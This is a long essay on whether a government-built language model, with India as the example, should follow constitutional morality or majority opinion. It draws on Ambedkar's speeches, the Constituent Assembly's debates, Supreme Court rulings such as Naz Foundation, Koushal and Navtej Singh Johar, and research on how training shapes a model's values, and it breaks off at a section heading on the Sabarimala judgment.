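# Should a state-built AI model follow constitutional morality or majority preference?

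## The choice a government faces when it builds a model

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text how to write answers to questions. A state-built model is one that a government builds, commissions or substantially funds for citizens and public offices to use. A public laboratory or a private firm can do the work, so long as the government keeps real control over how the model develops. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Singapore's SEA-LION, Switzerland's Apertus and the United Arab Emirates' Falcon models among the examples, and India's government funds several teams under its IndiaAI Mission.

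Governments give various reasons for the expense, such as poor coverage of local languages and the risk of depending on a foreign supplier. Values are another. Lu and colleagues argue that language models influence how issues get framed and which conclusions look reasonable, so a government that relies on someone else's model may lose control over how it handles history or national identity. Jain and Thakur, in a 2026 white paper for the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India, want India to govern its models in line with "the country's values, legal framework, and security interests". (The white paper is an explanatory brief and does not state official policy.)

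The difficulty is in the phrase "the country's values". Indians disagree with each other about what is right. The phrase could mean the principles in the Constitution, or it could mean what most Indians think today, and on some questions those come apart. Here are three that a user could easily type:

- The marriage question: a parent asks whether to stop a daughter from marrying outside her religion.
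- The couple question: a user asks whether it is wrong for two men to live as a couple.
- The temple question: a user asks whether women aged 10 to 50 should enter the Sabarimala temple, a hilltop shrine in Kerala that by custom kept them out.

A constitutional lawyer and a pollster could each answer all three questions, and there is no particular reason to expect their answers to match. A model's value target is whatever its developers train or instruct it to treat as right when people disagree.

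### Why a public model cannot avoid a value target

An obvious first thought is that a public model should stay out of it. It could report facts and decline to judge.

But declining also requires someone to decide which questions count as contested, and that decision already takes a side. A model that declines the couple question but advises a man and a woman on setting up a home treats one household as doubtful and the other as ordinary. If it declines the marriage question, the parent doesn't learn that an adult daughter has rights in the matter. A balanced list of considerations is probably better than a refusal, though someone still has to choose the considerations and their order.

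A model learns neutrality from data, as it does any other stance. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four small open models on one or the other of two popular sets of example answers and tracked their replies to 550 value-laden questions, such as whether to stop immigration. One model, from Meta's Llama family, learned from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Its average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of the training. When the same starting model learned from Alpaca, a machine-written set of task instructions, neutrality rose by 1 point and support for immigration by 15. Bhatia and colleagues think the likely cause is that GPT-3.5 tended to give guarded answers, which the model learned from WildChat. If so, a ministry that used WildChat would be adopting OpenAI's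 old view of when a model should avoid taking sides, quite possibly without knowing it.

A government that leaves the mix of opinions in its training data to chance can still end up with a model that leans towards one side, and more strongly than the data does. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differ. They trained three open models on mixtures that ran from 0 to 100 per cent of one group's answers, in steps of ten. On questions that the training had covered, the models sided with the more common opinion more often than its share of the examples would justify. Letting the models reason before answering removed most of this exaggeration, but they still favoured the more common opinion. Liu and colleagues note that developers can produce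 an imbalance like this without meaning to favour anyone.

The lean may also differ between languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral judgments changed with the language of the question and only partly matched human values. This matters in India, where the government wants its models to cover all 22 languages listed in the Constitution. Two parents who ask the marriage question in different languages might get different advice, even though nobody decided that they should.

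### Where values enter a model

Values enter a model at four places: the training data, preference training, charter training and the system prompt. The training data consists of a mass of text from which the model first learns language, and then a much smaller set of example answers that show it how to respond. In preference training, people choose between pairs of answers, and developers train the model to give the sort of answer people chose, usually using a learned reward score. Charter training replaces most of those human choices with judgments, usually made by another model, of how well an answer fits a model charter, a written list of principles. (AI companies often call such a list a "constitution", which is confusing in a discussion of actual constitutions.) The system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places ahead of every conversation and can rewrite in an afternoon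 without retraining the model.

Bhatia and colleagues found that training on example answers set most of a model's stances, and that ordinary preference training then changed them little. This seems to be because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets take nearly the same stance, so the model gets almost no signal about values. When the researchers built pairs that clearly differed in stance, preference training did change the models' stances.

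Much also depends on whether a government trains a model from scratch or adapts an open one. Training from scratch gives it control over everything but is very expensive. Adapting an open model is cheaper, but the government inherits whatever the original developer put in. Lu and colleagues point out that most "open-source" models come without full details of their training, so what the government inherits is hard to inspect.

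A government's choice between constitutional principles and public opinion is separate from its choice of training method. Constitutional principles fit naturally with charter training, and public opinion with preference training, but a ministry could also write a charter from poll results or pay constitutional lawyers to choose between the model's answers.

### Two ways of speaking for the people

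"Constitutional morality" has two meanings, and Indian arguments often shift between them. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the committee that drafted the Constitution, used the term to mean respect for constitutional forms and methods. In recent judgments, especially those of 2018, Supreme Court judges have used it to mean the Constitution's own values, such as equality and liberty, and have judged popular morality by them. Only the judges' meaning could give a model values to follow in answering the three questions above, because respect for proper procedure would not help a worried parent.

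Popular morality, which Indian lawyers also call "public" or "societal" morality, means the moral views that prevail in a society at a given time. The idea is too vague to train a model on. Majority preference is the measurable version, defined as the answer that most members of a stated population would choose, as found by a stated method. The choice of population can change the majority answer. For the temple question, the population might be all Indians, all Hindus, the people of Kerala, the shrine's devotees, or women between 10 and 50.

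Supporters of both targets claim to speak for the people. The Preamble to the Government of India's *The Constitution of India* (2024) opens with "We, the people of India" and records that the people gave themselves the Constitution in their Constituent Assembly on 26 November 1949. Constitutional morality draws its authority from that founding act. It is also partly protected from later changes of opinion, because much of the Constitution is entrenched, meaning that an ordinary legislative majority cannot change it. Majority preference draws its authority from the opinions of people who are alive and can be asked now. An appeal to popular rule therefore does not settle which target a public model should follow.

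### The word "morality" in Article 25

Indian law already has the same dispute. Part III of the Constitution of India lists *Fundamental Rights*, including equality before the law (Article 14), freedom from discrimination by the State on grounds such as religion, caste or sex (Article 15), and protection of life and personal liberty (Article 21). Under Article 13, any law that conflicts with these rights is void, including any custom that has the force of law. Article 32 guarantees the right to go to the Supreme Court to enforce them. Courts can strike down laws and official acts that violate these rights. This power, called judicial review, allows a few judges to overrule an elected majority.

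Most of these rights bind the State, so an instruction to "follow the Constitution" is hard to apply to the marriage question, where the parent is a private person. A few provisions do reach private conduct, such as the ban on untouchability in Article 17 and the rule in Article 15 on access to shops and wells, but Part III contains no rule for how a father should treat his daughter's engagement. The model's developers would have to extend the text from what a government may do to what a person ought to do, and reasonable lawyers could disagree about how far to extend it. If a court treated the answers of a ministry's own chatbot as acts of the State, however, the equality guarantees would presumably bind them directly.

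Article 25 gives all persons freedom of conscience and the right to profess, practise and propagate religion, "subject to public order, morality and health" and to the rest of Part III. Article 26 gives religious denominations the right to manage their own religious affairs, subject to the same three limits, but does not mention the rest of Part III. Neither article defines morality. If the word means public morality, a custom that most people accept can hardly violate it, so the limit has little effect on established practice. If it means constitutional morality, a custom that excludes women may violate equality however many people accept it.

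In September 2018, a five-judge bench of the Supreme Court voted four to one to lift the Sabarimala temple's bar on women aged 10 to 50 (Mohanty 2026, *Sabarimala case*). Petitioners sought a review, and in November 2019 the Court framed seven general questions about religious freedom for a larger bench, without upholding or overturning the ruling (Bar & Bench, *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case*). One of the questions is whether "morality" in Articles 25 and 26 includes constitutional morality (Supreme Court Observer, *Sabarimala Reference*).

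Nine judges heard the arguments in 2026. According to The Leaflet's *Sabarimala Reference*, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta argued for the government that the word "morality" means public morality, that constitutional morality "governs secular life", and that society's own understanding should govern religious rights. Narrain (2026) took the other side in *Constitutional morality and the future of minority rights in India*, an essay for the People's Union for Civil Liberties, writing that the outcome will matter greatly to people subjected to a "majoritarian morality".

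The judges reserved their decision on 14 May 2026, after 16 days of hearings. In late November, Justice B. V. Nagarathna hinted that it would come by 18 December. The decision may still leave the temple question unresolved because, as ThePrint explains, the reference concerns how to interpret religious freedom in general, not the merits of the temple case. The answer will also affect other disputes the Court attached to the reference, including whether Muslim women may enter mosques and whether Parsi women who married outside the community may enter fire temples.

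### Three tests for a value target

A government that has to pick a target can put the same three tests to each candidate.

Legitimacy depends on who sets the target and whether people who disagree have reason to accept their right to set it. The constitutional target would not be legitimate if a few judges or engineers read their own views into the text, nor would majority preference if a minority had to accept other people's votes on how its members may live.

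A target is specifiable if different judges, human or machine, reach the same result when they apply it to the same case. Constitutional morality would fail this test if competent lawyers, given the same principles, regularly gave opposite answers to the couple question. Majority preference would fail it if a small change in the survey's wording produced a different majority.

Drift is a change in what a target requires, whether through amendment, reinterpretation, shifting opinion or retraining. Some drift is healthy, because a public model shouldn't keep the views of its training year forever. A target fails this test if it moves for bad reasons or without anyone noticing, as when a new bench quietly reverses an old reading or a month of angry news swings a poll. On the temple question, a model that learned the 2018 ruling as settled law could be out of date before the end of December 2026.

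On most questions the choice of target makes no difference. People mainly want a public model to explain a form, translate a letter or help with homework. Bhatia and colleagues drew their questions from a collection of prompts that people in 75 countries had written with values in mind, and even there many prompts were purely factual. On plenty of moral questions, such as whether a pharmacist may sell spoiled medicine, constitutional principle and public opinion agree. They conflict on a small share of prompts, but these include questions about whom a person may marry, live with or worship beside, and the people harmed by a wrong answer are often few. Because the two targets overlap so much, a ministry could check a model against thousands of everyday prompts, find nothing wrong, and still not know which target the model follows.

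## What the Constituent Assembly argued

B. R. Ambedkar brought the phrase "constitutional morality" into Indian constitutional debate on 4 November 1948, when he presented the draft Constitution to the Constituent Assembly, which had been meeting since December 1946 to write it. In *What is constitutional morality?* (2010), the political theorist Pratap Bhanu Mehta finds only three or four scattered mentions of the phrase in the Assembly's discussions and thinks that only Ambedkar's has any intellectual significance. The historical evidence therefore comes mostly from one speech, in which Ambedkar used the phrase while explaining why the draft was so long.

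### The speech of 4 November 1948

Critics had complained that the draft reproduced many provisions of the Government of India Act 1935, the last statute under which Britain governed the country. According to Nayak's *Constitutional Morality*, Ambedkar saw no plagiarism in borrowing the fundamental ideas of a constitution, but he was more apologetic about the administrative detail. Most constitutions leave such detail to ordinary legislation. This draft had 315 articles and 8 schedules, much of it about how officials were to run the State.

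His defence started from George Grote, a nineteenth-century English historian of Greece. Grote had written that a government can be both free and peaceful only if constitutional morality has spread through the whole community. It is not enough for the majority to hold it, because a powerful and stubborn minority can stop free institutions from working even when it is too weak to take power itself.

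Ambedkar added that a country's administration has to suit its constitution, and that a government can pervert a constitution without changing its form by making the administration work against the constitution's spirit. He therefore thought it safe to leave the details of administration to the legislature only where people already have constitutional morality. He did not think that Indians had it yet. It was not a "natural sentiment", he said, and people would have to cultivate it. He called democracy in India only a "top-dressing" on soil that was essentially undemocratic. He concluded that the Assembly should write the details into the Constitution rather than trust future legislatures with them.

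This argument is about what to do when constitutional morality is missing, as is Grote's account of Athens. After the tyrant Hippias fell in 510 BC, the reformer Cleisthenes set up a democracy, but its government was weak and its ambitious nobles had not learned to respect any constitution. Since he couldn't count on their restraint, he used devices such as ostracism, a vote to banish a citizen. Ambedkar used a long constitutional text for the same purpose.

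### Forms and free criticism

Grote defined constitutional morality as "a paramount reverence for the forms of the constitution". In his account, people obey authorities that act within those forms, but they also speak openly, accept only definite legal control over what they do, and criticize the authorities' public acts without restraint. Every citizen also trusts, even in a bitter party contest, that his opponents hold the forms as sacred as he does.

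Constitutional morality, on this definition, combines obedience with criticism. A citizen who has it pays a tax that Parliament has properly passed, even while writing to the newspaper that the tax is a disgrace. The definition does not settle whether the tax is a good one.

Mehta reads Ambedkar's constitutional morality as, above all, allegiance to a constitutional form, even when it produces outcomes people dislike. Its main elements are self-restraint, acceptance that people will go on disagreeing, and suspicion of anyone who claims to embody the will of the people. Mehta's example is that Ambedkar cared a great deal about equality but did not want socialism in the Constitution, because socialists and their opponents both needed a framework in which they could contend. On this reading, constitutional morality is a way of conducting disputes, whereas Indian courts later used the phrase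 for a set of values that can decide them. The Wire (2026) reports that lawyers are still arguing over what Ambedkar and Grote meant.

The two readings would produce different models. Asked about women's entry to the Sabarimala temple, a model that treated constitutional morality as a set of answers would start from equality and probably answer that women should be allowed in. A model that treated it as a way of conducting disputes would explain where the court case stands. It would add that people who dislike the 2018 ruling may attack it in print and seek to overturn it in court, but may not block the path to the shrine. It would leave the user to decide whether women should be allowed in.

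Grote's definition helps only slightly with the marriage question. If people are subject only to definite legal control, a model can at least tell the parent that an adult daughter may lawfully marry outside her religion. But Grote was writing about citizens and public authorities, so applying his definition to fathers is a stretch.

A way of conducting disputes may be the easier of the two to specify, at least in part. Testers could ask a model to criticise a policy of the present government, then ask for the same criticism of a government run by its rivals, and compare the answers. "Unrestrained censure" would be a demanding standard for a model the government itself operates.

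The two readings overlap, though, because the forms of India's Constitution include enforceable rights. Mehta himself describes constitutional justice as defined by "certain rights and procedures". A model that followed the forms would have to answer that untouchability is illegal, which is a substantive answer. The readings differ on questions that the enacted rights don't settle. On those questions, a model of the first kind would reason from equality or dignity, while a model of the second kind would treat the matter as open and explain who decides it.

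### The speech of 25 November 1949

The day before the Assembly adopted the Constitution, Ambedkar said that however good a constitution may be, it will turn out badly if the people who work it are a bad lot. Chandhoke, in *Why we must save the lodestar of Indian democracy*, takes this as a warning that a power-hungry elite can strip a constitution of its force.

Ambedkar asked Indians to use only constitutional methods. That meant giving up bloody revolution, and also civil disobedience, non-cooperation and satyagraha (Gandhi's method of nonviolent resistance), which the independence movement had relied on. He accepted that these methods had been justified when no constitutional route was open, but thought the new Constitution removed that justification. Mehta finds the passage strikingly odd because it groups peaceful resistance with violence, and he traces this to Ambedkar's own experience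 of satyagraha as a form of coercion.

A ministry might find this part of the speech convenient. A model that followed it literally would discourage users from joining any campaign of civil disobedience, however peaceful. On this point the speech is a poor source for a model charter, and a developer using it would have to decide how much of Ambedkar's hostility to civil disobedience to keep. The Constitution itself protects peaceful assembly, so the model could not treat every demonstration as a breach of constitutional morality.

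Ambedkar also warned against hero-worship, which he thought led in politics to dictatorship. Mehta connects this warning to Ambedkar's wider reluctance to let the legislature, the courts or even the Assembly claim to speak with the people's authority. This reluctance is awkward for both constitutional morality and majority preference as targets, because presenting a public model's answers as what Indians believe, or as what the Constitution finally requires, would be the kind of claim Ambedkar wanted people to keep questioning.

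His last major theme was inequality. From January 1950, he said, Indians would enter "a life of contradictions", with one equal vote each in politics but deep inequality in social and economic life. He warned that if this lasted too long, those who suffered from it would destroy the political democracy the Assembly had built. Without fraternity, he said, equality and liberty would be "no deeper than coats of paint".

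This makes it hard to believe that Ambedkar thought good procedure was enough. Nayak finds him rejecting that view outright in *What Congress and Gandhi Have Done to the Untouchables* (1945). Ambedkar wrote that habits of constitutional morality may keep a constitutional government going, but that this is not the same as self-government by the people. Even with free elections and universal suffrage, he argued, voters might return the same upper-caste governing class every time. He believed a constitution's principal aim had to be to dislodge that class.

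Nayak thinks the 1945 book casts doubt on Mehta's reading, which relies only on the Assembly speeches. But the reading is at least partly compatible with the book, since Mehta accepts that Ambedkar struggled with the gap between constitutional forms and social justice, and argues that he chose allegiance to the forms without pretending they would deliver equality. Ambedkar seems to have thought constitutional morality necessary but far from enough. A model that only explained procedures would be consistent with the passage from Grote, but it would probably most help people who already have the money and standing to use those procedures.

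### A limit that nobody defined

Ambedkar did not explain in his speeches what "morality" means as a limit on rights. The word came from earlier work by the Sub-Committee on Fundamental Rights (1947), a ten-member body that included him. One of its drafts made several freedoms, such as speech and assembly, subject to "public order and morality", and K. T. Shah objected.

In the text that LiveLaw (2026) reproduces, Shah called morality "a very vague term" whose meaning changes substantially over time. He wrote that in a country of many religions and customs, getting everyone to agree on what it covered would be extremely difficult. He wanted his colleagues to define the word or drop the exception, because it could otherwise become "a tyranny of the majority".

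The final report of 16 April 1947 opens with a clause that defines "the State", "the Union" and "the law of the Union" but not morality. The word then appears, undefined, as a limit on the basic freedoms in clause 10 and on religious freedom in clause 16.

Two other clauses bear on the questions a model would face:

- **Religious denominations.** Clause 17 let them manage their own affairs "consistently with the provisions of this chapter", which included a ban on sex discrimination. Article 26 of the final Constitution has no such phrase. Had the 1947 wording survived, much less would now depend on what "morality" means at Sabarimala.
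- **Marriage.** Clause 40 told the State to try to ensure that marriage rested only on "the mutual consent of both sexes". It was a principle of policy that no court could enforce, but it came close to answering the worried parent. The final Constitution has no equivalent.

A developer who wants the framers' view on the marriage question can find one in a draft, but has to decide whether its absence from the final text is significant, and competent people could easily disagree about that.

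Shah's objection applies just as strongly to a model charter. If a charter tells a model to respect "morality", whoever judges the model's answers has to decide what the word means. Human judges would rely on their own upbringing, while a judging model would rely on whatever it had absorbed in training, and the ministry might never find out what that was.

Shah's objection does not show which kind of morality the Assembly meant. In April 2026 the advocate A. M. Singhvi read Shah's comment to the nine judges in the Sabarimala reference. He argued that the framers had chosen the word "morality" deliberately and that nobody had imagined constitutional morality as an additional limit on rights. But Shah feared majorities, and someone who shares that fear could use the same comment to argue against reading the word as public morality. The safest conclusion is that the sub-committee knew about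 the problem and left it for others to resolve.

### Who had elected the Assembly

Although the Preamble begins "We, the people of India", most Indians had no vote in choosing the people who wrote the Constitution. Voters elected provincial legislatures in 1945–46, and those legislators then elected members of the Constituent Assembly. The Election Commission of India's *Leap of Faith* records that the legislators had filled the 296 seats for British India's provinces by the end of July 1946. The rulers of the princely states, which Britain had not governed directly, helped select another 93 members.

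The right to vote in the provincial elections depended on property. Udit Bhatia's *Precautions in a Democratic Experiment* puts the electorate at about a quarter of the population. The Congress party wanted universal adult suffrage but accepted the restriction to avoid delay. The Cabinet Mission, the British delegation that negotiated the arrangements, also conceded that this would have been ideal, but thought preparing the electoral rolls would delay independence.

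The Constituent Assembly of India's *Constituent Assembly Debates* (1948) record that a member, Damodar Swarup Seth, raised this problem the day after Ambedkar's speech. He asked for a new Assembly elected by all adults, saying that the existing one could claim to represent at most 15 per cent of the population, and only indirectly. (Bhatia's figure of a quarter roughly fits this if it is a share of adults, who were about half the population.) Another member drew laughter by asking why Seth had agreed to join a body he thought unfit for the job.

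Seth also argued that villagers and labourers would have written a different constitution, with rights to work and to education and far more power for villages. He expected the reply that a future parliament, elected by everyone, could amend the text. He answered that amendment would meet legal difficulties and that the Assembly should not leave such an important task half-finished for others. The Assembly carried on with the draft despite his objections.

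Jawaharlal Nehru, who became the first prime minister, had offered a different defence when he introduced the Assembly's statement of objectives. As Chandhoke quotes him, he conceded that the Assembly was "not what many of us wished it to be" but said that its strength came from the people behind it. This had some merit, since the Congress had led a mass movement, but it was still a claim by leaders about people who had mostly not voted.

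The Assembly then gave those people the vote. The sub-committee had proposed in 1947 that every citizen aged 21 or over should have it, and the final Constitution adopted universal adult suffrage. Some members disliked the idea. Bhatia describes Thakurdas Bhargava's proposal to disqualify illiterate people for the first ten years, at a time when about 85 per cent of people could not read. Hriday Nath Kunzru wanted to restrict the vote for fifteen years because he feared demagogues. Prabhu Dayal Himatsingka said that many members disliked adult suffrage but "dare not say so". R. K. Sidhva called adult suffrage the greatest risk the Assembly had taken, but supported it because democracy would otherwise have no meaning.

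Seth was right about the mandate, and the founding election gives the constitutional target weaker support than the Preamble suggests. A better defence is that every adult could vote for later parliaments, which could amend the text. Mehta describes Ambedkar's position on amendment as a compromise between letting each generation renegotiate the constitution and fixing one generation's preferences for good. But this defence depends on living voters continuing to accept the constitution, so it makes public opinion relevant again.

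The Assembly did not endorse majority preference either. Many of its members doubted the judgment of ordinary voters. The Assembly still let those voters choose governments, but it protected certain rights from being overridden by an ordinary majority.

### From 1948 to a state-built model

Ambedkar was designing institutions for people whose habits he could not yet rely on. A ministry that runs a language model has a similar problem, because it can't be sure what dispositions training has produced. Ambedkar's remedy was to write detailed rules into the constitution, and it carries over quite well. A charter that only required the model to "respect constitutional values" would leave nearly everything to an untested disposition. A longer charter could specify what the model should tell a parent about an adult's right to marry, or how it should describe a ruling under review.

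Ambedkar's warning about administration applies even more closely to a state-built model. A government could publish an admirable charter for its model, leave the text unchanged, and still change how the model behaves by rewriting the system prompt. By Ambedkar's logic, the written rules would have to cover who may change that prompt and who may inspect it.

It is harder to say whether a machine can have constitutional morality at all, and the answer depends on whose virtue it is. Nayak explains that Grote thought it belonged to citizens and, through them, to their leaders. In 1861, John Stuart Mill described it as unwritten rules in the minds of people who hold power, which restrain how they use their legal powers. The constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey later used the phrase for the conventions that govern the Crown, the cabinet and Parliament.

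Ambedkar used both senses. In a lecture at Poona in 1952, he gave two examples of constitutional morality, both involving politicians. George Washington declined to stand again for president although he was almost certain to win. Britain's Labour party backed a Conservative prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, against Edward VIII's marriage plans when it could have exploited the crisis.

The case for extending this reasoning to a machine is strongest if a state-built model resembles these office-holders. It would speak with official authority to many people, and it could greatly help whoever controls it without breaking any law. Restraint might mean refusing to write flattering material about the ruling party in the government's voice, even if no statute forbade it. This use of constitutional morality also attracts less opposition than others. According to LiveLaw, Justice Nagarathna said in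 the April 2026 hearing that the Court had rightly used it to test the duties of constitutional authorities, although it might be too fluid for striking down legislation.

But a minister has to answer questions in Parliament and can lose office. Ambedkar favoured parliamentary government because it put the executive under what he called "daily assessment". Parliament can't hold a model to account in this way, so the duty of restraint seems to belong to the ministry and the developers. The model's answers are evidence of whether they have fulfilled that duty.

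In 1948 Ambedkar followed Grote in treating constitutional morality as a habit that citizens must acquire for themselves. The inference is weakest if the term is used in this sense, because developers can't give citizens the habit by training a machine. Grote's definition includes trust between opponents, and two neighbours who disagree about Sabarimala will not start to trust each other just because a chatbot is fair to both.

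A model might still help people learn the habit. Chandhoke reads Ambedkar as saying that a government attached to the constitution's morality should foster it in society, and a public model could be one way to do that. But a government might teach the obedience in Grote's definition and leave out the censure. People also learn to live with disagreement by disagreeing, so a model that explained the opposing case and invited a reply would probably teach them more than one that gave a verdict, whether from judges or a poll.

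## How Indian courts made constitutional morality a legal standard

Ambedkar saw constitutional morality as a habit that Indians had yet to acquire. Between 2009 and 2018, judges turned it into a standard for testing laws and official conduct. ThePrint's *As govt challenges ‘constitutional morality’ in Sabarimala reference* (2026) traces the courts' use of the phrase to *Kesavananda Bharati*, the 1973 case that limited Parliament's power to amend the Constitution, and to a 2001 ruling against J. Jayalalithaa's appointment as chief minister of Tamil Nadu. But Nayak thinks judges before 2009 mentioned it only in passing and showed no sign of meaning to build a doctrine on it.

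Nayak sorts the later judgments into two accounts of constitutional morality. Under the deeming principle, when a court decides whether "morality" justifies limiting a right, it deems the word to mean the Constitution's own values, whatever society thinks. Under the political ethics principle, constitutional morality requires ministers, governors and other office-holders to act in the spirit of the Constitution where written law leaves them discretion.

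| Judgment | Question | Answer | Vote | Nayak's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Naz Foundation* (Delhi High Court, July 2009) | May the State punish gay sex between consenting adults? | No | 2–0 | Deeming |
| *Koushal* (December 2013) | The same | Yes, until Parliament decides otherwise | 2–0 | Neither |
| *Government of NCT of Delhi* (July 2018) | May the centre's appointee block Delhi's elected government? | Only in exceptional cases | 5–0 | Political ethics |
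| *Navtej Singh Johar* (September 2018) | May the State punish gay sex between consenting adults? | No | 5–0 | Deeming |
| *Joseph Shine* (September 2018) | May the State punish adultery? | No | 5–0 | Not classified |
| Sabarimala (September 2018) | May the temple keep out women aged 10 to 50? | No | 4–1 | Deeming |
| *Supriyo* (October 2023) | Does the Constitution entitle same-sex couples to marry? | No | 5–0 (and 3–2 against civil unions) | Not classified |

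*Joseph Shine* is closest to the deeming cases. *Supriyo* came a few months after Nayak's article.

The references to constitutional morality may not have affected the results of these cases. If the courts would have reached the same results based on equality, liberty or dignity alone, a developer could put those rights in the model's charter and leave constitutional morality out.

### Naz Foundation, 2009

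Section 377 of the Indian Penal Code, which India's British rulers enacted in 1860, made "carnal intercourse against the order of nature" a crime even between consenting adults. The Naz Foundation, which works on HIV prevention, asked the Delhi High Court to exempt consensual sex between adults in private. According to the International Commission of Jurists, the High Court dismissed the petition in 2004 as academic, and the Supreme Court sent the case back to the High Court. The health ministry then supported the petition, while the home ministry opposed it.

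The High Court started from the right to privacy, which earlier judges had found in Article 21. Under that right, the State could intrude on private life only for a compelling interest, and the government argued that public morality was one. The judges replied that popular morality rests on shifting notions of right and wrong, and that if any morality could count as a compelling interest, it would have to be constitutional morality (judgment reproduced on Indian Kanoon). They quoted Ambedkar's 1948 speech in support, but Nayak notes that A. P. Shah, who wrote the judgment, later acknowledged that Ambedkar had a different idea of constitutional morality.

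The judges used the phrase "constitutional morality" to stop the government from defending the law by pointing to how many people disapproved of gay sex. This fits the deeming principle only loosely, because the word "morality" came from the government's argument and Article 21 has no morality exception that a court could interpret.

The judges separately found that the law breached Articles 14 and 15, so the result did not depend on the phrase "constitutional morality". They wrote that the law failed the equality guarantee "under any standard of review". In their view, it breached Article 14 because punishing private, consensual acts did nothing to protect women and children, and the government's own AIDS agency had said that enforcement drove the infection underground. They held that it breached Article 15 because sexual orientation is analogous to sex.

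But they did need the idea behind the phrase. The government had said that one purpose of Section 377 was to enforce society's morality, and the law plainly served that purpose. The equality argument therefore works only if that purpose is not legitimate. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), which the High Court quoted at length, the United States Supreme Court had already said that moral disapproval is not, by itself, a legitimate reason for such a law.

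The High Court's conclusion is harder to reconcile with its rejection of popular morality. The court called inclusiveness the underlying theme of the Constitution, and also a value "deeply ingrained in Indian society". The second claim is about what Indians have traditionally believed, which historians and pollsters could dispute.

### Koushal, 2013

Four years later, two judges of the Supreme Court of India reversed the decision. They applied the same articles of the Constitution and reasoned about equality, privacy and Parliament's role without using the phrase "constitutional morality".

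They began with a presumption that laws are valid, because Parliament represents the people and understands their needs. Parliament had amended the Penal Code about 30 times, most recently in 2013 on sexual offences, and had left Section 377 alone even though the Law Commission recommended deleting it. The judges also held that the section punished certain acts and did not target any group. They said that the Naz Foundation had given too few particulars of discrimination. Reported cases showed fewer than 200 prosecutions in over 150 years, and LGBT people were "a miniscule fraction" of the population. (Earlier in the judgment they had cited an official estimate of 2.5 million men who have sex with men.)

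In *Koushal*, the judges answered *Naz* by deferring to Parliament's inaction rather than directly to majority preference. They did not ask what Indians thought, and they said that a court cannot strike down a law merely because society's perception of it has changed. On that reasoning, a poll showing most Indians in favour of repeal would have made no difference. Parliament's inaction may have reflected public opinion, but it could equally have reflected embarrassment or a lack of time. The judges left Parliament free to repeal the section.

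*Koushal* suggests that the words "equality" and "liberty" can't be specified on their own, since two benches of experienced judges read them and reached opposite results. Adding constitutional morality might not have helped, because a judge can agree that public disapproval is a bad reason for a law and still think that Parliament should be the one to repeal it. But it would at least have weakened the argument based on the small number of people affected, since a right that exists partly to protect minorities can hardly get weaker because the minority is small.

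### Government of NCT of Delhi, July 2018

Delhi has an elected chief minister and a lieutenant governor appointed by the central government. The two disagreed over who could decide what, and health and education projects stalled. Article 239AA(4) lets the lieutenant governor refer a difference of opinion on "any matter" to the President. The Supreme Court held that "any matter" does not mean every matter, and that the lieutenant governor must normally accept the elected government's decisions.

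As Nayak describes the majority opinion, Chief Justice Dipak Misra used constitutional morality to measure whether a disagreement was serious enough to refer. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, concurring, used it to say that office-holders should treat each other as partners and try to reach decisions by consent. Justice Ashok Bhushan did not engage with the idea in his separate opinion, which suggests that the text and the ordinary principle of representative government were enough.

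Here judges used constitutional morality to support elected representatives, so they do not use it only against majorities.

Nayak classifies two other cases as political ethics. In *Narula* (2014), the Court refused to bar people facing criminal charges from the cabinet, but said the country could legitimately expect a prime minister not to choose them. In the 2018 case on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, the government had kept making enrolment compulsory after the Court told it to stop. Chandrachud, dissenting, thought constitutional morality obliged the government to comply. The majority excused the government and did not mention the phrase.

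None of this would help a model answer a worried parent. It could apply to the ministry that runs the model, for example if officials kept using the model to decide welfare claims after a court ordered the ministry to stop.

### Navtej Singh Johar, September 2018

Before the Supreme Court reconsidered Section 377, *Puttaswamy* (2017) had removed most of the legal basis for *Koushal*. Nine judges declared privacy a fundamental right in that case. Human Dignity Trust's *Case Digest Johar v India 2018* (2019) records that they called *Koushal* a "discordant note" in the Court's rights decisions and sexual orientation "an essential attribute of privacy". In 2018, five judges overruled *Koushal* and held that the State could not punish consenting adults. After *Puttaswamy*, privacy and equality were enough to support that ruling, and the judges probably needed constitutional morality less than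 judges had in 2009.

Three of the judges gave the phrase different meanings, which matter more to a developer than the result does:

- **Misra** described a set of virtues, such as inclusive pluralism, that every organ of the State should show while the Constitution turns a hierarchical society into an egalitarian one.
- **Justice Rohinton Nariman** found its content in the Preamble and the chapter on fundamental rights.
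- **Chandrachud** came closest to Ambedkar. He described it as a mental attitude that citizens should acquire, and said that courts must step in as "external facilitators" where society has failed to acquire it.

Nariman reads "constitutional morality" as a label for existing text, which a charter writer could simply copy. Misra's virtues would add something to that text, but a judging model would have to work out what they require. Of the three readings, only Chandrachud's clearly supports a public model in telling users what attitude to take towards their neighbours. Nayak objects that courts adopting this reading would have to explain why they, and not politics, should decide what citizens' morality contains.

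In a 2019 dissent in the Sabarimala litigation, Nariman added the Directive Principles to his list. These are policy goals in the Constitution that no court can enforce, and *Naz* had also counted them as part of the Constitution's "conscience". They include prohibiting alcohol (Article 47) and preventing cow slaughter (Article 48). A model could therefore answer questions about alcohol and beef quite differently depending on whether its charter used Nariman's 2019 definition or the one he gave a year earlier.

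### Joseph Shine, September 2018

Section 497 of the Penal Code punished a man who slept with another man's wife without the husband's consent. A wife could not prosecute her own husband for an affair. All five judges struck the section down, and ThePrint reports that they found it breached Articles 14, 15 and 21 because it treated a wife as her husband's property. They also said constitutional morality must prevail over social morality.

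That sentence seems to have added little, because a law that allows adultery with the husband's permission has an equality problem whatever anyone thinks of adultery. But the phrase has made the ruling easier to attack, and in 2026 the central government asked the Court to disown the reasoning.

The judges did not say that adultery was acceptable. Justice Indu Malhotra called it a moral wrong against the spouse and the family, but asked whether it wronged society enough to be a crime. It also remained a ground for divorce. If a developer turned *Joseph Shine* into a training example in which a user asks whether to have an affair, and marked "the Supreme Court has upheld your right to" as the better answer, the model would learn something that none of the five judges decided.

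### The Sabarimala judgment, September 2018

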